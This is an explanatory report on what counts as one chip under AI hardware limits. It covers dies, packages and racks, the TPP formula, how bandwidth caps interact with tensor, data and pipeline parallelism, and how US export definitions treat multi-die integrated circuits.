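# What Counts as One Chip in Limits on AI Hardware

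## Dies, packages, racks and per-chip limits

A per-chip limit on AI hardware caps some property of each chip, such as how fast it computes or how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Since October 2022, the United States has used such limits to decide which AI processors companies need a licence to export to China. Researchers who study possible AI treaties have proposed other per-chip limits.

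Anyone who applies a per-chip limit has to know what counts as one chip. This was simple when a processor was one piece of silicon in one housing. NVIDIA has more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). It now builds each of its leading AI processors from two pieces of silicon and also sells them in racks of 72, with fast links between all of them. A limit could apply to the piece of silicon, the two-piece processor or the whole rack. The regulated unit is whatever the limit applies to, and the boundary is the line around that unit.

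### From the die to the data centre

Chipmakers print many copies of a circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. The dies that do most AI work are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform very large numbers of multiplications at once.

A package is the housing that holds one or more dies and connects them to a circuit board. In an AI processor, the package usually also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor dies. NVIDIA's Blackwell, a GPU design from 2024, has two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM in each package. *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (Tirumala and Wong, 2024) lists a bandwidth of 10 terabytes per second (TB/s) for the link between the dies and 8 TB/s for the memory. Blackwell's successor, Rubin, also has two dies per package, and NVIDIA gives its memory bandwidth as 22 TB/s.

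The next level is the circuit board, which holds several packages. NVIDIA mounts two Blackwell packages next to one Grace, a general-purpose processor (CPU), and connects them with NVLink-C2C, a link that runs at 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s). NVIDIA calls this three-package assembly a "superchip", so product names don't reliably show where a chip ends. Boards also use PCI Express (PCIe), the industry's standard link between a processor and devices such as network cards and storage. A Rubin package has a sixth-generation PCIe connection of up to 256 GB/s. The seventh generation doubles that to 512 GB/s (Solomon and Lowman, 2026, *Why Chip-to-Chip Is Becoming the New Unit of AI Scale*).

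A server is one or more boards in a case with power and cooling. NVIDIA's server for Blackwell racks is a flat tray with two Grace CPUs and four Blackwell GPUs. The GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast link between packages. In 2022 NVLink connected eight GPUs, about as many as fit in one large server.

By 2024, NVLink connected all the packages in a rack. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 Blackwell packages, and nine switch trays connect each package to all the others. Each package has 18 NVLink connections of 100 GB/s, or 1.8 TB/s in all, and the 72 packages together have about 130 TB/s. Engineers call a group of packages connected by links this fast a scale-up domain. Rubin doubles the NVLink bandwidth per package to 3.6 TB/s.

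Ordinary data-centre networking, usually Ethernet or a rival standard called InfiniBand, connects racks to one another. Its speeds are usually given in bits per second rather than bytes. Each of the 64 ports on NVIDIA's Spectrum-4 switch carries 800 gigabits per second in each direction, which is 100 GB/s at eight bits to the byte. NVIDIA describes a 100-megawatt site with about 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which would fill some 550 racks.

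Links mostly get slower with distance. For a Blackwell GPU, the two big drops in bandwidth come at the edge of the package, from 10 TB/s to 1.8 TB/s, and at the edge of the rack, from 1.8 TB/s to network ports of a few hundred gigabytes per second at most. Those are the two obvious places to draw a boundary based on the hardware. The edge of the circuit board is not really such a place, because NVLink, which reaches across the rack, gives the GPU twice as much bandwidth as its link to the CPU on its own board.

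### Why one processor has two dies

A lithography tool prints circuits by shining light through a patterned mask called a reticle, and it can expose only a limited area at once. Solomon and Lowman put that limit at roughly 850 square millimetres. NVIDIA's largest dies have been near this limit for years. According to Tirumala and Wong, they measured 815 square millimetres in the Volta generation, 826 in Ampere and 814 in Hopper. The number of transistors rose from 21 billion to 80 billion over those three generations only because the transistors shrank. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors on more than 1,600 square millimetres, which is too large an area to print as one die.

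Defects are the other reason to split a processor. A flaw in the silicon can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. Suppose flaws occur at random, averaging one per 1,000 square millimetres (an invented rate, for illustration). The chance that a die of area A has no flaws is e^(−A/1,000), which is about 45% for an 800-square-millimetre die and about 67% for a 400-square-millimetre die. So a designer can get more working silicon out of a wafer by making small dies and joining the good ones. A chiplet is a die designed to be joined with others in one package.

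This second reason does not explain Blackwell very well, since both of its dies are about as large as the tools allow. Tirumala and Wong write that NVIDIA considers it better to make each die as large as possible before adding another, because communication within a die is denser, faster and more energy-efficient than any link between dies.

*Seizing the Bandwidth Scaling of On-Package Interconnect in a Post-Moore's Law World* (Chirkov and Wentzlaff, 2023) describes three common ways to join dies inside a package. The cheapest is to run wires through the substrate, the base layer of the package, but only relatively few wires fit. The second is to use an interposer, an extra layer between the dies and the substrate, often made of silicon, with much finer wiring. It is expensive because it has to be big enough to hold all the dies. The third is to use a silicon bridge, a small piece of interposer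 that the manufacturer places only where two dies meet.

None of these makes communication between dies as fast as communication within one. Chirkov and Wentzlaff give a delay of about 20 nanoseconds between two cores on the same die and about 140 nanoseconds between cores on different dies in AMD's EPYC server processors, which use substrate wiring. Still, the difference can be small enough for programmers to ignore. NVIDIA says that the two dies of Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 version of Blackwell, function as a single accelerator in its programming system, CUDA.

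NVIDIA had put more than one GPU die in a product before. Del Sozzo and colleagues point to four boards from the Kepler and Maxwell generations of the 2010s, among them the K80, whose dies exchanged data through a relatively slow PCIe switch on the board. What changed with Blackwell was the speed of the link. Its two dies share 10 TB/s, about five and a half times what the package has for NVLink to all other packages put together. (Del Sozzo and colleagues, who needed a consistent unit for measuring progress, counted every multi-die product as one GPU, the K80 included. For their purpose that is a reasonable choice. A regulator might not want to treat a K80 and a Blackwell alike.)

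### Limits on computing speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the US limits. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS says it wants to restrict China's ability to modernise its military with advanced computing, including supercomputers and AI models that could help design weapons. A cap on each chip's computing speed serves that aim fairly directly, because a buyer limited to slower chips needs more of them, along with more power, space and networking, to do the same work.

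BIS measures speed by total processing performance (TPP). The formula, which appears in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all processing units on the integrated circuit.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of these operations. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the headline speed on a datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies.

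TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes because chips handle shorter numbers faster. As Del Sozzo and colleagues note, halving the bit length usually doubles the speed, and the multiplication cancels this out. A chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that does 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Vendors also advertise higher speeds for "sparse" data, in which the chip can skip many zeros, but BIS uses only the speeds for ordinary dense data.

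The B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, shows why the rule about the highest value matters. Del Sozzo and colleagues give its speed as 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits:

- At 8 bits: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000
- At 4 bits: 14,000 × 4 = 56,000

Its TPP is therefore 56,000. A TPP of 4,800 is enough by itself to put an integrated circuit in the most tightly controlled part of entry 3A090, the US control-list entry for advanced computing chips, so the B300 is at nearly twelve times the line. (Chips with a lower TPP can also fall under the entry if they pack enough performance into each square millimetre of silicon.)

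The 56,000 figure covers both dies. The formula adds up the processing units "on the integrated circuit", so the result depends on whether that term means the die or the package.

### Limits on external bandwidth

External bandwidth is the rate at which data can cross the boundary of the regulated unit. The reason to cap it is that one package cannot train or run a leading AI model alone, so developers have to divide the work. Tirumala and Wong describe several ways to do this. Developers can give each GPU different layers of the model, split every layer across several GPUs, or spread out the "experts", separate sub-networks of which the model uses only a few at a time. The last two methods need a very fast network because the GPUs have to exchange partial results constantly. Slow links can therefore make a large collection of fast chips much less useful than its total computing speed suggests.

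*Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the first US rule, of October 2022, as setting one threshold for processing power and another for interconnect speed. The bandwidth limit was 600 GB/s, added up over all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to volatile memory, as the law firm Covington explained in *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). NVLink on NVIDIA's Ampere generation has exactly that bandwidth, with 12 connections of 50 GB/s each. BIS seems to have based the limit on an existing product rather than on what training requires, though the match alone can't prove it. BIS removed the bandwidth limit in October 2023.

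Treaty researchers want to use bandwidth caps to let a country run AI models without being able to train large new ones in secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very little bandwidth to the outside. A model answering questions sends out only text, which takes almost no bandwidth. In training, the chips must keep exchanging gradients, the long lists of corrections to the model's internal numbers, which would need more bandwidth than the cap allows. This cap applies to the group as a whole rather than to each chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds a looser variant, which replaces the fixed group with an adjustable cap on how many chips may connect or on the total bandwidth between them.

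It is unclear how well these limits would work. Developers keep finding ways to train models across distant sites with less communication, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts that this will make caps on chip networking much less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the literature contains no quantitative analysis of which bandwidth threshold would stop leading-edge training and still permit legitimate scientific computing.

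### One-way and two-way bandwidth

Most of these links carry data in both directions at once, so their speed can be stated either as the rate in one direction or as the sum of both, which is twice as high for the same hardware.

NVIDIA's advertised 1.8 TB/s for NVLink on Blackwell is the sum of both directions. Each package has 18 connections with two lanes in each direction, and each lane carries 200 gigabits per second. Each connection therefore carries 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, each way, and all 18 together carry 900 GB/s each way. NVIDIA's 10 TB/s for the die-to-die link is almost certainly a two-way total as well. Tirumala and Wong call both figures "bidirectional", and AnandTech interpreted the 10 TB/s the same way in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* when the product came out. Network vendors, by contrast, usually quote one direction.

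| Link | What it joins | Each way | Both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die-to-die link | Two dies in a Blackwell package | 5 TB/s | 10 TB/s |
| NVLink, fifth generation | A Blackwell package and the rest of its rack | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| NVLink-C2C | A Grace CPU and its two Blackwell packages | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| PCIe, sixth generation, 16 lanes | A package and other devices in the server | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s |
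| 800-gigabit network port | A server or rack and the wider data centre | 100 GB/s | 200 GB/s |

A bandwidth cap is ambiguous by a factor of two unless it specifies whether to count one direction or both. The 2022 limit of 600 GB/s explicitly counted both directions, so it corresponded to 300 GB/s each way.

If the boundary is the package, Blackwell's largest external connection is NVLink, at 1.8 TB/s. If the boundary is each die, the 10 TB/s link between the dies is also external, and it is bigger than all the others combined. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters seeking case-by-case review of a sale to China to report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, excluding bandwidth to other integrated circuits on the same package. This rule requires reporting but sets no cap on that bandwidth. A cap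 could use a different definition, but it would have to specify whether the link between two dies sold as one chip counts.

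## How moving the boundary changes what a bandwidth cap does

Suppose a rule caps the external bandwidth of every unit, and a manufacturer then puts two dies into a package that used to hold one. Traffic between those two dies now stays inside the package, so it no longer counts against the cap. How much the buyer gains depends on what the dies were sending each other, which depends on how developers divide the work of training.

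The calculations here ignore any slowdown from traffic inside a unit. This is roughly right for dies in one package, and it should become more accurate as links inside packages improve. Chirkov and Wentzlaff cite an engineering roadmap that predicts the bandwidth density of these links will double or triple every two years.

### Splitting each layer across dies

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of nearly identical layers. For every token (a word or part of a word), a layer receives a list of h numbers, multiplies it by large tables of weights, and outputs a new list of h numbers. These lists are called activations, and h is the hidden width. In tensor parallelism, every processor holds a slice of each weight table and does its share of each multiplication.

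*Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way of slicing layers across processors that needs little communication. A layer has two blocks, and each block multiplies by one set of weights and then by another. The method cuts the first set by columns, so that each processor can compute its part of the intermediate result alone, and the second set by rows. Each processor then has a full-length list of partial sums. An operation called an all-reduce adds these lists together and gives every processor the total. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, and two in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

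A common way to do this is to arrange the n participants in a ring. Pieces of the list travel around the ring once to collect the sums and again to distribute them, so each participant sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the list. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that no method can do better if the processors do the adding themselves.

Now take T dies, each doing P operations per second, with k dies in each unit. The dies in a unit add up their own partial sums first, so the unit joins the ring as a single participant and n = T/k. For N tokens going forward through one layer:

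- The computation is about 24Nh² operations, according to *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021). Together the dies need 24Nh²/(TP) seconds for it.
- The communication is two all-reduces of Nh numbers, at 16 bits (2 bytes) each. Each unit sends 2 × 2(n − 1)/n × 2Nh = 8Nh(n − 1)/n bytes.

Dividing the bytes by the seconds, and putting T/k for n, gives the bandwidth that each unit needs:

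P(T − k)/(3h) bytes per second, each way.

The number of tokens cancels out. For example, let P be 10^15 operations per second, h be 16,384 and T be 8. These values are close to those for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes training it with that width and eight-way tensor parallelism on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which have a 16-bit peak of about 10^15 operations per second.

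| Dies per unit | Units | Each unit sends | All units together send | Each unit sends if the network does the adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 142 GB/s | 1,139 GB/s | 81 GB/s |
| 2 | 4 | 122 GB/s | 488 GB/s | 81 GB/s |
| 4 | 2 | 81 GB/s | 163 GB/s | 81 GB/s |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the dies in pairs removes more than half of the total external traffic. But the cap applies to each unit, and the external bandwidth each unit needs falls by only 14%. The big drop comes when all eight dies are inside one unit, which then needs no external bandwidth.

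The effect is clearer in the last column, where network equipment does the adding. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph mention this option, which roughly halves what processors have to exchange. Each unit sends its list once and receives the total once, which takes TP/(6h) however many units there are. In that case, units of two or four dies need exactly as much bandwidth as single dies.

Several assumptions went into the table:

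- The dies run at their peak speed. Meta's GPUs achieved about 400 trillion operations per second, which brings the figures down to 57, 49 and 33 GB/s.
- The 24Nh² leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. For the 8,192-token sequences that Meta mostly used, this adds at most about 8% to the computation, and so lowers the bandwidth need slightly.
- The formula assumes a standard layer with 12h² weights. Llama's layers have a different shape but almost the same total, about 11.9h².
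- The figures are for the forward pass. The backward pass has the same two all-reduces and twice the computation, so it needs half the bandwidth.

*The Life of a Token* (2026) gives figures of the same order in a worked example. Eight GPUs take 3 milliseconds for a layer's forward pass, with two all-reduces of 50.3 megabytes each. Using a ring, this would require 59 GB/s per GPU, or 50 GB/s per unit if the GPUs were joined in pairs.

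Faster dies need more bandwidth, so a fixed cap becomes stricter as dies improve. Each die of NVIDIA's B300 does about 2,250 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the dies still send 16-bit activations, single dies need 320 GB/s and pairs need 275 GB/s. The 2022 US limit allowed 300 GB/s each way, which is enough for pairs but not for single dies.

These figures are averages, and they understate the bandwidth the dies need if they have to stop computing while they communicate. *Compass* (2026) describes simple implementations in which computation and communication take turns. *Echo* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because the all-reduce comes between two multiplications, and the second can't begin without its result. With a 142 GB/s link, single dies that wait would be idle half the time. To cut waiting to a tenth of the time, they would need nine times as much bandwidth, about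 1,280 GB/s, which is more than the 900 GB/s each way that NVLink gives a whole Blackwell package. Developers can overlap some of the communication with other work, so the real need is between 142 and 1,280 GB/s.

### Copies that exchange gradients

In data parallelism, each group of processors has its own copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the batch, the text that the model learns from between two updates. The groups then add their gradients together with an all-reduce. This happens only once per batch, but each gradient contains one number for every parameter in the model.

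Take M dies in total, k to a unit, and suppose for now that each unit has room for at least one whole copy. For a model with W parameters and a batch of b tokens:

- With 16-bit gradients, each of the n = M/k units sends 2(n − 1)/n × 2W = 4W(n − 1)/n bytes per batch.
- Training takes about 6W operations per token, so a batch takes 6Wb/(MP) seconds.

Each unit therefore needs

2P(M − k)/(3b) bytes per second, each way.

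This has nearly the same form as the tensor-parallel result, and the size of the model cancels out. But M is usually in the thousands, so subtracting k hardly changes anything. Each unit sends about the same amount of data however many dies it has. Larger units also mean fewer units, so the total traffic falls about k-fold.

For much of Llama 3's training, Meta ran 128 copies of the model on 128 GPUs each, with about 16.8 million tokens per batch and the 400 trillion operations per second mentioned above. A unit of 128 GPUs has to send 258 GB/s. Doubling the unit to 256 GPUs lowers this only to 256 GB/s but cuts the total for all units from 33 to 16 TB/s. Scher and Thiergart calculated 131 GB/s for the same run, about half as much, because they assumed that each group sends its gradients only once, to a central server that adds them up. The real traffic was higher than either estimate because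 Meta added up the gradients at 32 bits.

The k-fold saving requires the dies in a unit to hold the same part of the model, so that they can add their gradients together before sending anything. If they hold different parts of one copy, there is nothing to add, and a two-die package sends twice as much as a single die. A developer with two-die packages therefore has to choose whether to use the link between the dies for tensor-parallel traffic or to combine gradients. Tensor parallelism would usually get the fast link, because its traffic is frequent and hard to overlap with computation.

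Mixture-of-experts models need more bandwidth for their gradients. If each token uses only one parameter in ten, the computation per token is a tenth as large, but the copies of the model still have to exchange gradients for every parameter. They therefore need ten times the bandwidth that the formula gives.

### One cap shared by more dies

If a unit contains k dies, a cap of C per unit leaves each die with C/k of external bandwidth. Larger units therefore have less external bandwidth per die, which works against the gain from moving traffic inside the unit.

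Suppose the cap is 50 GB/s each way (an invented figure) and the eight dies from the first table send only tensor-parallel traffic. The table below shows how fast they run as a share of their speed with unlimited bandwidth.

| Dies per unit | External bandwidth per die | Speed if dies wait for data | Speed if they never wait unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 GB/s | 26% | 35% |
| 2 | 25 GB/s | 29% | 41% |
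| 4 | 12.5 GB/s | 38% | 61% |
| 8 | 6.25 GB/s | 100% | 100% |

Merging helps in every row, despite the smaller allowance per die, because the number of dies is fixed at eight. A buyer might instead replace eight single-die packages with eight two-die packages. T is then 16, and each package needs 285 GB/s, twice as much as before. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) likewise reports that each GPU's traffic grows in proportion to the size of the group minus one if the number of tokens per GPU stays fixed. Under the 50 GB/s cap, the sixteen dies would do only about 15% more work than the eight did, or no more if they never wait unnecessarily.

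Merging dies into one unit can make a bandwidth cap more restrictive for expert traffic. Each token has to travel to whichever die has the expert it needs, and that die could be anywhere in the group. With experts spread evenly over 64 dies, a single die sends 63/64 of its tokens elsewhere. A two-die unit sends away 62/64 of two dies' tokens, which is nearly twice as much traffic under the same cap. Traffic per unit starts to fall only once a unit contains a large part of the group.

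Developers can also avoid sending tensor-parallel traffic across a slow boundary by using pipeline parallelism there instead. Each unit then computes a few consecutive layers and passes its activations to the next unit. Meta used tensor parallelism within each eight-GPU server and a pipeline of 16 stages between servers. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* reports that a 162-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs trained fastest with the same arrangement, when each tensor-parallel group filled exactly one server.

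Pipeline traffic is light. Splitting Llama's 126 layers over 128 dies puts about one layer on each die, so a unit of k dies does 24Nh²k operations at a speed of kP and then sends 2Nh bytes. Because k cancels, a unit of any size sends P/(12h) bytes per second, or 5 GB/s.

Under a lower cap of 10 GB/s, tensor parallelism between single dies that wait for data would run at 7% of full speed, while pipeline traffic would still fit. (Gradients would add to this traffic, but developers can cut them drastically, as described below.) A long pipeline creates idle time, because the last stage has nothing to do until work reaches it, and the first waits at the end for results to come back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph give the idle share for a simple schedule as (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m), where p is the number of stages and m is the number of pieces that the batch is cut into. Each copy of Llama had 16 sequences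 per batch, so m is 16 if each piece is one sequence.

| Dies per unit | Pipeline stages | Idle share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 89% |
| 2 | 64 | 80% |
| 4 | 32 | 66% |
| 8 | 16 | 48% |

Larger units help a lot here, and even pairs nearly double the useful working time, from 11% to 20%. The real gap is probably wider, because the idle share in the last row falls to about 10% if a unit takes several separate slices of the model instead of one continuous slice. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, this method needs at least as many pieces as stages, so it suits 16 stages but not 32. They also describe a newer schedule with no idle time, which needs at least 2p − 1 pieces for p stages, or 31 for 16 stages and 127 for 64. Developers can't get more pieces just by enlarging the batch, because beyond a certain size extra text barely improves the update.

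### The least communication any method needs

All of these figures are for particular ways of dividing the work, and a developer under a cap would look for better ones. In *Communication lower bounds for distributed-memory matrix multiplication*, Irony, Toledo and Tiskin (2004) proved a minimum amount of communication for every conventional method of multiplying matrices, meaning one that calculates each entry as a sum of products. The minimum does not cover some faster methods, such as Strassen's. In a preprint with the same title, Irony and Toledo note that the result holds even if each node of the machine has several processors, so a node can stand for a unit with any number of dies.

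Irony and Toledo's proof divides a node's work into phases. In each phase the node sends and receives S numbers in total, where S is how many its memory can hold. In one phase it can use at most 2S entries from each matrix, S that were already in memory and S that arrived. These are enough for at most 4√2 × S√S multiplications. A node with Q multiplications to do therefore needs about Q/(4√2 × S√S) phases, and must move at least about Q/(4√2 × √S) numbers. Later researchers improved the constant. *Tight Memory-Independent Parallel Matrix Multiplication Communication Lower Bounds* (Al Daas, Ballard and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best possible lower bound is 2Q/√S when memory is limited.

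Putting k dies in one unit multiplies both Q and S by k, so the unit's minimum external bandwidth grows by a factor of k/√k = √k. If memory is too plentiful to be the constraint, a different bound applies and the minimum grows by a factor of k^(2/3). Doubling the number of dies in a unit thus raises the minimum by 41% or 59%, depending on which bound applies. The minimum per die falls as k grows, but more slowly than each die's share of a fixed cap.

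When memory is the limit and the cap is low enough to hold the dies back, putting k dies in each unit reduces the work a fixed number of dies can do by a factor of √k, but increases the work a fixed number of units can do by the same factor. The effect of larger units therefore depends on whether a buyer's total is limited by how many dies it can get or by how many units.

In the first table, the need falls as units grow because the small group of dies can all fit in one unit. The bound rises because it applies to a multiplication so large that it always fills many units. Traffic under a practical method grows in the same way as the bound. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that for large groups it is best to cut the weight tables in both directions, into roughly square blocks. The traffic per participant is then proportional to 1/√n for n participants, so halving the number of units by doubling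 their size raises each unit's traffic by 41%.

For an H100, the bound is very low. Its 80 gigabytes of memory can hold 40 billion 16-bit numbers, and the square root of that is 200,000. At 5 × 10^14 multiplications per second, the die has to move at least 2 × 5 × 10^14/200,000 = 5 billion numbers per second, or 10 GB/s sent and received combined. Units of two, four and eight such dies would need 14, 20 and 28 GB/s. In the tensor-parallel example, a single die sends 142 GB/s and receives the same amount.

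Most of that gap comes from the size of the matrices. To reach the minimum, a die has to do about 100,000 multiplications for every number it moves, which requires blocks about 200,000 entries on each side. Llama's layers are only 16,384 wide, and in the tensor-parallel example a single die does about 7,000 multiplications for each number it sends.

Developers also can't change the order of training much, because each layer depends on the output of the one before and each update depends on the previous update. To finish in a reasonable time, they have to spread each step over many processors, which makes the blocks even smaller. Every message also has a delay that more bandwidth doesn't remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that these limits, along with the limit on useful batch size, become serious obstacles for very large training runs.

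### Methods for slow links

Newer training methods reduce gradient traffic far more than tensor-parallel traffic. The main way to reduce tensor-parallel traffic is to send shorter numbers. Most systems still send 16-bit values, according to *Echo*, and switching to 4-bit values would let the same link carry nearly four times as many. The bandwidth needs in the first table would fall from 142, 122 and 81 GB/s to about 36, 31 and 20. Simply rounding to 4 bits makes training unstable, so *Echo* also compensates for the rounding errors. *TACO* (2026) also compresses this traffic during training. With either method, the need for bandwidth between units still disappears only when the whole group is inside one unit.

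A method called DiLoCo can cut gradient traffic by a factor of hundreds or thousands by having the copies train separately for many steps before combining what they have learned. If they combine every 100 steps, the 258 GB/s for each Llama group falls to an average of 2.6 GB/s. The bursts are still as large as before, but a later version also lowers the peak by sending fragments of the model at different times. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version from a Google team in which the copies don't wait for each other. Models trained this way performed about as well as those trained with ordinary data parallelism.

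Scher and Thiergart assume that developers could also compress the gradients by a factor of 100. Their estimate for each Llama group then drops from 131 GB/s to about 13 MB/s. They call this a rough estimate, partly because the evidence for such strong compression comes from fine-tuning existing models rather than training new ones.

Combining the copies less often can make the model worse. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), eight GPUs trained a model over links as slow as home internet connections. Going from 100 to 1,000 steps between exchanges raised the share of time the GPUs spent computing from 36% to 85%, but it also raised the model's perplexity, an error measure, from 18.7 to 28.2.

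These methods make a unit's memory more important. A cap of 100 MB/s would allow gradients at 13 MB/s but not a pipeline's 5 GB/s, so each unit would need to hold a whole copy of the model. The trillion-parameter model in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* had a saved training state of 13.8 terabytes, about 14 bytes per parameter. At that rate, before counting activations, one 80-gigabyte die could hold a model of at most about 6 billion parameters, a pair could hold 12 billion, and a unit of eight could hold 46 billion. A copy of Llama's largest model would need at least 70 such dies inside one boundary.

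## What US export law treats as one integrated circuit

US law applies its speed limits to each "integrated circuit". The version of entry 3A090 that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) adopted controls "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" above certain speeds. TPP covers all the processing units on one circuit, so the speeds of two dies are added together if the dies form one integrated circuit. If they form two, a company can sell both without a licence as long as each stays below the limit.

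### The definitions

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, define several kinds of integrated circuit but don't define "integrated circuit" or "chip". A note to 3A090 refers exporters to a list of examples in an older entry, 3A001.a. The 2001 edition of *Category 3*, the electronics part of the control list, names monolithic, hybrid, multichip, film-type and optical integrated circuits in that entry. The list of examples was still in force when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) corrected its punctuation, and BIS relied on it again in 2023.

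Three of the types matter for AI processors. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* has these definitions:

- **Monolithic integrated circuit:** a combination of circuit elements, such as transistors, formed "in or on a single semiconducting piece of material, a so-called 'chip'". The manufacturer forms them by diffusion, implantation or deposition. The elements must also count as "indivisibly associated" and perform the functions of a circuit. An ordinary die fits this definition.
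- **Multichip integrated circuit:** "two or more 'monolithic integrated circuits' bonded to a common 'substrate'".
- **Hybrid integrated circuit:** a combination of integrated circuits, or of integrated circuits and other electronic parts, that performs a specific function and meets four conditions. It contains at least one unencapsulated device (one without a housing of its own), typical chip-production methods connect the parts, users replace it as a whole, and it can't normally be taken apart.

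US export law defines a "substrate" as "a sheet of base material with or without an interconnection pattern" that can hold integrated circuits, discrete components or both. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the base layer of a package. A discrete component is a single part, such as a transistor or resistor, in its own housing with its own external connections.

US export law also defines a three-dimensional integrated circuit as dies or active layers with vertical connections that run completely through an interposer, a substrate, a die or a layer. Many packages with an interposer probably meet both this definition and the multichip one.

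The definitions overlap, because one integrated circuit can contain others. Each processor die in a Blackwell package is a monolithic circuit, and the two dies together are a multichip circuit. BIS uses "integrated circuit" for both the individual dies and the combined circuit. For example, its 2026 rule on sales to China refers to bandwidth between integrated circuits on the same package, which implies that a package can hold several.

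Under 3A090, one integrated circuit can have several dies in one package, and the processing units on all of them count towards its TPP. This follows from the technical notes, which define performance density as TPP divided by die area and include all the advanced "logic dies", in the plural, in that area.

### Several packages on one circuit board

The law is much less clear about dies in separate packages. In its 2023 analysis of the new rules, CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, wrote that exporters should calculate TPP "at the highest level of integration, up to and including a circuit board". On this reading, a company could not avoid the limit by splitting a processor into chiplets or by putting several separately packaged chips on one board, because it would need a licence if the board as a whole exceeded the threshold. CSET said the controls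 had worked this way since October 2022.

TPP applies to each integrated circuit, and CSET argues in a footnote that the legal definition is broad enough to include several packages bonded to a printed circuit board. CSET cites no BIS decision on such a board, so its case depends on the definitions.

The definition of a substrate supports this reading. A printed circuit board fits the definition because it is a sheet of base material with an interconnection pattern and holds integrated circuits. A substrate can also hold discrete components, which by definition have their own housings, so it can hold packaged parts as well as bare dies.

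The definition of a multichip circuit fits less well. It requires monolithic circuits bonded to a common substrate, and a Blackwell package is not monolithic. A board with two such packages has four processor dies, but each die is attached to the base of its package, and only the packages are attached to the board. The regulations don't define "bonded", so it is uncertain whether this indirect attachment is enough. Even for single-die packages, someone could argue that soldering a package to a board is not bonding.

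A board of fully packaged chips would not normally be a hybrid circuit either, because it has no unencapsulated device. It better fits the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of an "electronic assembly", a set of electronic components, including integrated circuits, that are connected to perform a specific function, replaceable as a whole and "normally capable of being disassembled". The last condition is the opposite of the one for hybrid circuits, so the drafters seem to have distinguished a circuit from an assembly partly by whether people can normally take it apart. Still, no definition rules out a board being both an electronic assembly and a multichip circuit.

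Some other definitions also support treating the package as the limit. The definition of microprocessors expressly includes sets of chips designed to work together, whereas the 2023 version of 3A090 has no such provision. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a note to 3A090.a, the stricter tier of the entry. A related definition counts the transistors on all the advanced logic dies "within the final package". BIS wrote that definition for a different calculation, but it shows the agency adding dies together and stopping at the package.

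The strongest official statement against CSET's reading is a 2023 reply by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to a public comment. The commenter was confused because another entry, 4A003, already limited computers by Adjusted Peak Performance, a formula that adds up several processors. BIS replied that 3A090 and 4A090 "control items based on the performance of a single chip", while the other formula covers multiple chips. In everyday language, a board with eight packaged processors has eight chips, so BIS seemed to rule out adding up their performance.

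The two positions are compatible if BIS was using "chip" as shorthand for "integrated circuit". It was explaining why two entries use different measures, and nobody had asked it what counts as one chip. On that reading, its reply would exclude adding up the processors in a whole computer but allow adding up those on one board. "Chip" can't mean one piece of silicon here, as it does in the definition of a monolithic circuit, because a two-die package would then be two chips and the plural "logic dies" would make no sense.

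This reading of BIS's reply is possible but strained, since few people would call a board with eight processors a single chip. More of the official text supports treating the package as the boundary, though none of it clearly excludes the board. An exporter whose product's legal status depends on the answer can ask BIS for a formal classification.

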